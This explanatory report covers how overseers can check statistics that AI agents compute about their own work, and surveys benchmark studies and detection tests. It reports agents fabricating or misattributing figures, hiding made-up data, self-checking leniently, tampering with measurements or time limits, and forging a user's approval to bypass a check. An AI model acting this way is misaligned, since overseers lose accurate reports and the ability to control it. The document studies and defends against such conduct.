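# Overseeing AI agents that compute the statistics in their own reports

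## What it means to oversee an agent through its own figures

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing and running programs, sending messages and filling in forms. Its overseer is the person or organisation that decides what it may do. A monitor is a program, another model or a person that examines the work on the overseer's behalf. Overseers rarely watch the work itself. They read reports about it, and often the agent writes the report and calculates the numbers in it. A self-computed statistic is a figure about the agent's work that the agent calculated, or whose calculation it could influence. For example, if an agent repaired the scoring program, its score is a self-computed statistic even if a person later ran the program.

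For example, an insurance company might give an agent 2,000 claims to settle. The agent decides each claim, then marks each of its decisions correct or incorrect under the company's rules. It reports 1,884 correct decisions, or 94.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.0 percentage point. (A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples.) The agent also provides a written summary of the work and, for every claim, a stated confidence that the decision was right. The company will let the agent work unattended if the true rate of correct decisions is at least 93%.

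On paper the agent passes, since the whole interval, from 93.2% to 95.2%, is above the 93% threshold. The margin is thin, though. A rate of 93% means 1,860 correct decisions, so if 25 of the 1,884 decisions marked correct were actually wrong, the true rate would be below the threshold. With only four fewer correct decisions, the lower end of the interval would fall below 93%. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which claims arrived. The usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.942 × 0.058 / 2,000), gives about 0.010 and assumes that all 2,000 marks are right. If the agent marked 40 bad decisions as good, the true count would be 1,844 (92.2%), but the report would still show 94.2% plus or minus 1.0 percentage points.

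### Why overseers rely on such figures anyway

The insurer could read all 2,000 files. At fifteen minutes a file, that would take 500 hours, roughly three months of one person's work, and the insurer used an agent to avoid those hours. It could instead check a random sample, in which chance alone decides which files are included and every file has a known probability of selection. This takes much less time, but whoever reads the sampled files must still know the policies well enough to notice a bad decision.

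Reading the agent's log instead of the claim files may not save much work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach a two-word answer, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. If the insurer's 94.2% is correct, a checker opens about sixteen sound files for every faulty one. Volume is also a problem for AI developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's own model, Claude, now writes a large majority of the code in the company's production codebases.

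### The chain from record to report

Several steps lie between the claim files and the "94.2%" on the page. The process starts with the raw records, which are the item-level data or log behind a statistic. The analysis code then turns those records into a figure. An error at any step carries through to the reported figure.

| Link | Who controls it | An honest error | A falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
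| Raw records | The company keeps the claim files; the agent writes the decisions and the marks | The agent misreads a policy clause and marks a wrong refusal as correct | The agent changes a mark after seeing the total |
| Choice of records | The agent, unless the overseer fixed a rule beforehand | A filter drops claims with no date, which happen to be the hard ones | The agent drops failures as "incomplete" |
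| Analysis code | The agent | The program counts reopened claims twice | The program counts half-right decisions as right, but only in this report |
| Execution | Whoever runs the machine, often the agent | The program reads last month's file | The agent runs ten variants and keeps the best |
| Result | Whoever can write to the output file | A later run overwrites the output | The agent types a new number into the file |
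| Report | The agent | The agent copies a figure from the wrong column | The agent writes 94.2% with no result behind it |

The choice of records is the easiest link to abuse. Suppose the log holds 2,040 claims and the agent leaves out 40 failures. The real rate is then 1,884 out of 2,040, or 92.4%, even though the code, the run and the report are all faultless. Records can also be left out without bad faith. Passi and Singh note that a phrase like "removed outliers" in a scientific paper can hide consequential judgements about which measurements count as errors. Sometimes records are missed by accident. Anthropic ran an automated scan of its training environments for incentives towards power-seeking, and the scan failed on 4% of them, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. People then reviewed the missing environments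 and found them no more worrying than the rest, which resolved most of METR's doubt. The same share of the insurer's claims would be 80, more than three times the 24 that separate the agent from the threshold.

Faulty code can produce output that looks correct. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers were testing agents on videos of fruit flies. One task was to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting for the difference shifts every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

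Another case from the same laboratory is more awkward because the number was right. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off by averaging for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers discovered that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they went through the agent's steps. Checking the final figure against a known answer could not have caught this, and the shortcut could easily fail on the next batch of flies.

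### What the agent hands over, and how it fails

The insurer receives quantities, a summary and estimates of uncertainty, and each has to be checked differently. Anyone with the records can recount the 1,884. A summary is much harder to check, because every sentence in it can be true even if it omits that a third of the mistakes affected the same group of claimants. A stated confidence of 90% can be tested only across all the claims given that label, since a 90% forecast should be wrong one time in ten.

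The simplest failure is honest error, like the shifted video frames. Misattribution, or reporting a real figure as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run, is often an honest error too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a clear example. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.) Anthropic measured how often attackers could hijack its models with instructions hidden in what the models read, and compared runs with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Because of a configuration error, some runs labelled "without thinking" had used it. Anthropic corrected the settings. The label mattered, because in the corrected computer-use results, attacks on the earlier model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts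 with thinking and 3.57% without.

Selective reporting means reporting favourable results and leaving out the rest. People do this too. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that 0 of 16 staff members believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR objected that this somewhat overstated the result. Three staff members had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after a follow-up. The zero is accurate, and the system card gave a fuller account, but a reader who sees only the zero will think the result was stronger than it was.

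Fabrication means reporting a figure that no computation produced. Agents can also invent other evidence. While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model passed it by making up a quotation from the user. Anthropic reports that such workarounds of its restrictions occurred in under 0.01% of monitored completions.

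An agent can also interfere with the measurement, which researchers call measurement tampering. It changes what produces the figure, so that a correct calculation gives a false result. Passi and Singh describe a related case in which the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent with that kind of access to a scoring program could change the pass mark. Interference is hard to catch by repeating the calculation. If the agent has altered the marks in the insurer's log, anyone who counts them again will get 1,884.

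### How much intent matters

The cause of a wrong figure hardly matters to the insurer's decision. If the true rate is 92.2%, letting the agent work unattended is a mistake whether it misread a clause 40 times or lied 40 times, and checking those 40 files against the rules reveals the errors either way. An overseer can't check the agent's motive like this. Asking the agent why it did something only yields another report from the agent, which Passi and Singh call a poor substitute for a reliable audit.

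Whether an agent intends to deceive affects which checks work. Errors caused by a bug turn up in a random sample about as often as in the rest of the claims. But an agent that wants to pass can put its falsifications where it expects nobody to look, or clean up the files once it learns which ones the overseer has picked. So the overseer has to keep the choice unpredictable and lock in the agent's marks before drawing the sample. One way to lock them in is to store a hash of the file that contains them, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents that practically always changes if even one character does. The overseer can then detect later edits by calculating the hash again and comparing it with the stored one.

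Intent also affects what the insurer can conclude from a single fault. If the fault is a bug, the insurer can correct the code and run it again, but a deliberate fabrication gives it reason to doubt every other figure from the same agent. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, however. Anthropic interprets the workarounds found in its monitoring, including the invented quotation, as the model trying to finish the user's task, with no independent goal. An agent may therefore produce false evidence without a hidden agenda, simply because doing so helps it complete the task.

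### Anthropic's disclosure and what followed

AI developers are in the insurer's position too, because they use models to help test models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The model could therefore influence the analysis code, the execution and the reading of the result.

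Anthropic identifies the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A misaligned model is one with goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic did not think this risk was significant with Opus 4.6, because it believes models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of that kind, and because it found no evidence of such goals in this model.

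Both reasons concern the model's intent, so neither gives any assurance against ordinary bugs that a well-meaning model introduces into a scoring program. Such a bug can change a score as much as a deliberate edit can. Anthropic comes closer to this problem when it then warns that teams in a hurry may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". The second reason is also weak because the search for misaligned goals is itself an evaluation, and Anthropic does not say in that passage whether the model helped to repair it.

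METR's review gives some outside evidence on the two reasons, which also appear as claims in Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk. METR agreed with both, and agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. But it was "uncertain" about a further claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment. One ground for doubt was that models may recognise artificial test scenarios and behave differently in them. METR also learned privately that one set of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, which slightly raised its expectation of unnoticed faults in others. For important reviews it recommended using several different language models, ideally with people verifying their judgements. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR reports rephrasing one minor point.)

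In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the account of the release decision has no counterpart to the Opus 4.6 passage. Anthropic does admit there that it found oversights late in the evaluation process, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and trusting too much in monitoring of the model's written reasoning. By August, Anthropic was having Claude review its risk assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section for that review.

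The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how such a review works. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about "selection rather than accuracy". For instance, the card reported one incident but covered two similar observations, which staff had grouped with it, only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to describe those two, and that it considered them less concerning.

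This is better than letting a model check its own report, and the reviewer did find omissions that an outside reader could not have found. But the review is not independent, because the same company trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and chose what it could see. The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, which is a reason for caution when Claude models judge each other. Anthropic says it is the first model to show this bias since Claude Opus 4.7, so Mythos 5 apparently does not have it.

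Models still produce figures for these documents. Anthropic's card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share that scored 6 or more. cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the real prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

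## How often agents report numbers their work does not support

Most of the evidence comes from scientific research, where an agent that writes a paper leaves behind code, logs and result files that an examiner can compare with the paper's numbers. The largest recent comparison is in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. Nine agents wrote 135 papers for the benchmark, and 114 (84%) failed a check of whether the paper gave an honest account of the work.

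### 135 papers and one strict check

Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies, so there was no answer key. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. It had to run the experiments and submit a new paper with its own code and logs. Agents had no time limit, and those that stopped early could resume in up to five rounds.

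An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then graded each paper four times against an integrity rubric, a list of conditions that an honest paper must meet whatever its results. For instance, the numbers in the paper had to trace to log entries. The agents knew the conditions before they started. A condition counted as met if the judge marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings, and a paper passed only if it met every condition.

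| Agent | Papers that passed (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Papers with numbers that contradict the records (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
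| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

The strict pass mark explains part of the 84%. The judge applied about 18 integrity conditions per paper on average. If an agent met each of 18 conditions 90% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, of its papers. At 98% per condition, the share would be 70%. So a fairly small difference in how often agents meet each condition can produce a large difference in pass rates, as it does between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But strictness doesn't explain the results of the six lowest-scoring agents, because none of their papers would have passed even if meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough.

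In 90 of the failing papers, the text misdescribed what the code did. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had never completed.

An agent can produce a false figure while checking its own work. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished. This program took its list of runs from the launch program instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Recounting the 41 runs would only have confirmed the figure. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' working records and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

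### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent's paper can fail an integrity check without containing invented results, and many of the failures are mundane. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, sorted the judge's verdicts by type of condition. Code and paper disagreed in 52% of the relevant verdicts, and in 38% the judge could not trace numbers to the records. Hard-coded values, which are results typed into a program instead of calculated by it, turned up in only 1%. The mundane failures include a paper that claims 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another that claims ten repeated runs where the agent made nine.

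The same researchers then checked individual numbers by hand. They took 256 from 18 submissions and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The remaining six appeared nowhere in the files. Because the sample had too many easily traced numbers, the researchers weighted the results to correct for this, and misattributed numbers then made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

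Some examples:

- A paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method. In the files, that value was a standard deviation from a different run.
- A paper credited its new method with a fidelity (a measure of closeness to the intended quantum state) of 0.9992. The baseline method, which the new one was supposed to improve on, had produced that result.
- A paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57. The only matching entry recorded that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

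The insurer's 94.2% could be wrong in the same way. It might be the rate for last month's claims, or the share of claims settled on time. Searching the agent's files for "94.2" would find the number in either case.

In the part of the hand-checked sample that the researchers held back for final testing, about 69% of individual reported results were traceable after weighting, so roughly three in ten lacked the right support. That is serious but far below the 84% failure rate for whole papers. The sample is small, and both annotators belonged to the research team. The second annotator worked without seeing the first one's labels, and the two agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both examined. That count includes four labels that the first annotator had corrected to fit the written rules.

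The six numbers with no record don't prove fabrication, because the record would also be missing if the agent had calculated a number and forgotten to save it. Some were quotations from earlier papers, some seem to be quantities that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, and others had no apparent source.

Finding a number in the files doesn't rule out fabrication either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of reported figures to create values that were certainly wrong, and about 87% of those values appeared somewhere in the agents' files. Almost the same share of the unsupported numbers, 47 of 53, had a match. The altered values were close to real results, so they probably matched more often than wholly invented numbers would. Still, some of the 47 may be inventions that matched by chance, and the 1.57 could be one of them. Recognisable mistakes, such as a standard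 deviation in place of an error or a baseline result under the new method's name, are better evidence of misattribution.

### Choosing the best result

A report can mislead even if every number in it is real and correctly labelled. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of InnovationEval, a study by Owen (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working records show that they knew about it. Once Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

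An agent can overstate its success rate by reporting only its best batch. Suppose the insurer's agent has a true success rate of 92.5% and handles ten batches of 2,000 claims. The batch rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.925 × 0.075 / 2,000), or about 0.59 percentage points. The highest of ten such rates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. An agent that reported only that batch would therefore report about 93.4%, which is above the insurer's threshold of 93%. Anyone who recounted the batch would get the same figure.

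Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents could consult several AI review tools, which gave conflicting assessments. According to Research & Development World, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

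The judge in *Into the Unknown* found selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant verdicts. Selective reporting may be rare in those tasks, or the judge may have seldom detected it. Detecting it requires knowing about the runs that the agent left out.

### Tasks that no agent could complete honestly

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when the honest answer is that the task is impossible. One of its 33 tasks supplied a data file with nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the file and wrote a maintenance schedule for them.

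Yang and colleagues found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) across seven models. Other papers tend to cite 34.2%, but that figure also includes runs with poor or incomplete methods and no misconduct, so it is not a rate of fabrication. Models differed widely here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one of the 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro in twelve. The researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well their labels agreed.

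These agents worked under unusual pressure. Their instructions forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the missing-data tasks with and without those instructions:

| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with made-up data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
| Agent made up data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

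The pressure hardly affected whether agents made up data, but it greatly affected whether they admitted it. This matters because the overseer writes the instructions. An insurer that tells its agent to settle every claim, with no option to mark one as undecidable, makes the agent more likely to invent data without saying so.

However, agents often disclosed a limitation in a separate section and left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. A manager who reads only the headline figure would still be misled.

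### How far to trust the rates

The 84% comes from an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents and gave its own papers the best marks. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the original scientists, who assessed some of the papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had met its research goal. But Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists to trace numbers to the logs, so this agreement is weak support for the integrity verdicts.

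Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, based on Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while the first judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, so the gap between agents is better established than the overall failure rate.

Newer models do better in some cases. Claude Opus 5.5 passed four papers, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 passed none, and GPT-6 Astra passed 11 against six for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus 5 met fewer of the conditions than the older Opus 4.8. The score for Opus 5.5 may also be too high, because the judge applied only two or three conditions per paper on whether numbers were traceable and probably checked mainly headline results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran an automatic checker over all the numbers, it confirmed a source for 14% of those from Opus 5.5, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

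Some of the difference between agents may come from the software around the models. Most of the models ran in their makers' own agent software, and the program that checked submissions for completeness crashed more often for some of the Claude agents. Running time seems to matter less. Papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the link disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent.

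Comparisons with earlier studies are rough. According to Lee and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the tasks in MLR-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research by Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025). That is close to the 2026 figure of 84%, but "invalid" covers more than false reporting, and the tasks and grading were different. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) evaluated the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. Coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Seven papers are too few for a reliable rate. These studies show that the problem is older than the current models, but not how fast it is shrinking.

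### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

The closest thing to field data on whole reports comes from Analemma, a company that left a research system running in public and let it choose its own topics. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the 166 papers the system wrote. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code, logs and raw output examined 140 of them and flagged integrity problems in 39 (28%). Of the 282 reviews, 21 described fabricated results.

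Several things may explain why this rate is much lower than 84%. The system could publish a negative result, so it had less need to make an experiment look successful. It also checked the numbers in each draft against the source files before finishing a paper. On the other hand, the reviewers may have missed more than a judge that worked through a fixed list of conditions four times, and 45 of the papers had only one reviewer. Analemma also ran the study of its own product, and two of the named reviewers co-wrote the study.

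Access to the files probably made a large difference to what the reviewers found. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of two other research systems by Luo and colleagues. The auditor in that study correctly judged whether something was wrong 53.7% of the time when shown only the finished paper, and 81.5% of the time when given the working files.

Other evidence from autumn 2026 consists of individual cases. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, searched for papers that describe their own results as placeholders. Shah listed 20 submissions to ICLR 2027, a major machine learning conference, and more than a dozen preprints with such statements or unfinished entries. The abstract of one preprint reports a success rate of 100.0%, but the caption of the supporting table describes the values as a planning scenario, not measurements. Shah stresses that these cases don't establish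 whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. The search also can't show how often papers report placeholder results, because it finds only papers whose authors left the admission in.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, hidden mistakes and made up data (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). In one, which resembles the case of the empty data file in SciIntegrity-Bench, a model that couldn't find the data it needed invented plausible historical values and concealed this until someone asked it directly (Li Jia, 2026, *When AI Starts to "Lie"*, a Chinese news report). OpenAI found all six while training or evaluating models over the previous six months (Jiang Ailing, 2026, *"Concealing Errors", "Fabricating Information"*, also in Chinese). The incidents confirm that the behaviour occurs outside academic benchmarks, but they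 don't show how often customers encounter it.

The nearest figure for everyday work is Anthropic's finding that its model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure measures a different kind of misbehaviour and includes only the cases the monitoring caught. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions would be unlikely to check reported numbers against a results file, so it could miss, for example, a reported 94.2% that belongs to another month.

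## Testing reported figures for internal consistency

Investigators of research fraud often have only the published paper, because its authors can refuse to share their data. Investigators have developed tests for this situation, which check whether a paper's figures are consistent with each other, arithmetically possible, and plausible as results of chance. An insurer that has only its agent's report could run many of the same tests in seconds.

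### Averages that cannot occur

The simplest of these tests is GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017. It works on averages of whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. Suppose a report says that 28 customers gave an average rating of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 28 × 3.47 is 97.16, so the nearest possible totals are 97 and 98. Those totals give averages of 3.46 and 3.50, so 28 whole-number ratings cannot average 3.47. The average, the number of customers or the description of the scale must be wrong.

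With 28 ratings, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values between one whole number and the next are possible averages, so a randomly chosen value would fail the test 72% of the time. With 100 or more ratings, every two-decimal average is possible, so none can fail.

This is why GRIM can't test the insurer's 94.2%. One claim in 2,000 is 0.05 percentage points, so the possible rates are 94.10%, 94.15%, 94.20% and so on, which include every percentage with one decimal. The insurer could restore some of the test's power by asking for two decimals. Only 20 of the 100 two-decimal values in each percentage point are possible, so an invented 94.23% would fail.

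Breakdowns give the insurer more to check. Suppose the agent reports that it handled 95.0% of 1,200 motor claims correctly, 93.5% of 600 home claims and 92.0% of 200 travel claims. Each percentage matches only one whole number of claims: 1,140, 561 and 184. These add up to 1,885, but the headline figure is 1,884. A difference of one claim wouldn't change the insurer's decision, but it shows that at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

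Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 articles from leading psychology journals. They could apply it to only 71, of which 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine data sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Those nine came from authors who were willing to share, so the most serious problems may be in the other twelve.

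### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology papers usually print the p-value next to a test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size), so anyone can recompute the p-value from those two numbers.

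A free program called statcheck checks reported p-values automatically. As *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) explains, the program converts an article to plain text, searches it for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. If an article reports a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < .05, the p-value for exactly 2.0 is .055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded statistic could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613, so statcheck accepts the result.

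Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles and extracted 258,105 results. Of the articles with such results, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and 12.9% contained a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. The rates per p-value were 9.7% and 1.4%. Mismatches that changed significance were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%), which may mean that authors round in their own favour or check unwelcome results more carefully. A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. If someone types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic, the p-value fails the check even though it is correct.

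Some of the flags are false alarms. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, objected that the program can't handle p-values that researchers have properly corrected, for instance because they ran many tests. Such a correction changes the p-value but often leaves the printed test statistic and degrees of freedom unchanged. The program can then flag a paper that made the correction and pass one that wrongly left it out. An automated scan had flagged 18 results in one of Schmidt's own papers, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms.

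The developers answered with *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), which found that statcheck caught between 85.3% and 100% of real inconsistencies, depending on the settings, and correctly passed at least 96% of consistent results. It also found that statistical corrections were more common than the developers had first estimated, but didn't explain the high error rates in psychology. From the same data, Schmidt calculated that the program caught only 52%.

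These two figures are compatible. By Schmidt's count, statcheck made 29 correct flags and 19 false ones in 1,120 tests, missed an estimated 27 errors and failed to recognise 435 of the tests. If about 5% of the unrecognised tests contained errors, as in the sample overall, they account for roughly 22 of the 27 misses. The other five would then be in tests that statcheck did recognise, where it caught 29 of 34 errors, or 85.3%. So statcheck is fairly accurate on the tests it recognises, but it fails to recognise many. Even so, 19 of its 48 flags were wrong, because real errors are rare enough that a small false-alarm rate produces many of the flags.

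Statcheck has serious trouble reading results from text. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings of text. Statcheck missed results that had a semicolon in place of a comma, or another number between the test statistic and the p-value. When Böschen tried 52 made-up statistics named after the upper- and lower-case letters of the alphabet, statcheck extracted 46 and wrongly treated 43 of them as chi-square tests. Statcheck may therefore report no errors simply because it extracted no results to check.

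Statcheck would probably find little in the agent-written papers discussed earlier. Few journals outside psychology use the APA format, and papers on machine learning or quantum computing mostly report scores in tables, which statcheck usually can't read. An overseer can still apply the same principle by recomputing any reported figure that other reported figures determine. The insurer's margin of plus or minus 1.0 point passes, since it follows from 94.2% and 2,000 claims. A margin of 0.4 points would fail, because it would require about 13,000 claims.

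### Rebuilding the data from an average and a spread

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) goes further than GRIM by looking for whole data sets that fit the published figures. Heathers, Brown and two colleagues released it in 2018, after investigating papers by the food researcher Brian Wansink. By then, seven of Wansink's papers had been retracted, according to CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted*.

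The program needs the average, the standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from the average), the sample size and the range of the scale. It starts with any set of values with the reported average. Then it repeatedly raises one value and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the spread but not the average, until the standard deviation also matches. Repeated runs can produce different data sets, and the investigator looks at what they have in common.

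Suppose a report gives an average of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.73 for 20 customers' ratings of an agent from 1 to 5. Only two combinations of ratings fit: three 3s and seventeen 5s, or one 2, three 4s and sixteen 5s. If the report also quotes a customer who gave the agent a 1, it contains an error. A standard deviation of 1.20 would be impossible, because the maximum for 20 ratings with this average is 0.98.

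SPRITE samples possible data sets, so a failed search doesn't prove that none fits the reported figures. A newer program, CLOSURE, lists every data set that fits but can take too long on large samples. Neither program helps with the insurer's headline figure, because every mark is either correct or incorrect. The percentage therefore fixes the standard deviation, and the only data set that fits is 1,884 correct marks and 116 incorrect ones, in any order.

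### Groups that are too similar or too different

Some tests check whether figures are plausible rather than whether they are possible. The best known applies to randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Papers on these trials usually begin with a baseline table, which compares the groups' average age, weight and so on before treatment. Chance produces differences of a predictable size between the groups. People who invent a trial tend to make the groups too alike, or sometimes too different.

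In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), the anaesthetist John Carlisle tested the baseline tables of 5,087 trials. For each variable, Carlisle calculated a p-value for the difference between the groups, then combined these into one p-value per trial. If the trials were properly randomised and the method's assumptions held, the combined values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 10% below 0.05 or above 0.95. The actual share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

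The test separates retracted trials from the others on average, but is poor at identifying individual trials. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it flagged eight of the 72 retracted trials and 82 of the 5,015 others. Chance alone would produce at most about one of those 82, so fraud, error or a faulty assumption must account for nearly all of them. The eight are also hard to interpret as a detection rate, because journals retracted some of the 72 trials over ethical approval rather than false data.

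Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, challenged the assumptions of Carlisle's method, which treats the variables as independent. Taller patients tend to have larger lungs, so a chance difference in height usually comes with a difference in lung capacity, and the method counts the two as separate pieces of evidence. If ten variables all have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the combined score is too large by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. An imbalance that chance would produce in 1 in 44 trials then appears to be one that chance would produce in 1 in 17,000.

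Many trials also use more than simple chance to assign patients. They may balance the groups within each hospital, for example, which makes the groups more alike than the test assumes. Senn's other objection is that published trials aren't a random sample of those that researchers run, because an imbalance at the start can affect a trial's result and journals prefer positive results.

Carlisle replied in the comments that many of the assumptions were wrong for some trials, but that the paper had already listed most of these problems. Its purpose was to test a model that might detect fabrication, and most of the mismatch probably came from the model. Senn agreed that Carlisle had been more careful than many who reported the findings.

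*Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (Barnett, 2022) found in simulations that testing whether p-values are evenly spread gives many false positives when data are skewed or rounded. Barnett's alternative model did better, but when applied to 2,245 published trials, it flagged some tables that simply had an unusual layout or reporting errors. Barnett recommends the model for targeted checks of trials or authors under suspicion.

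If an insurer's agent said it had divided claims at random between two procedures, the insurer could check this with a baseline test. If one procedure received much smaller claims, the division probably wasn't random, and comparing the two success rates would be misleading.

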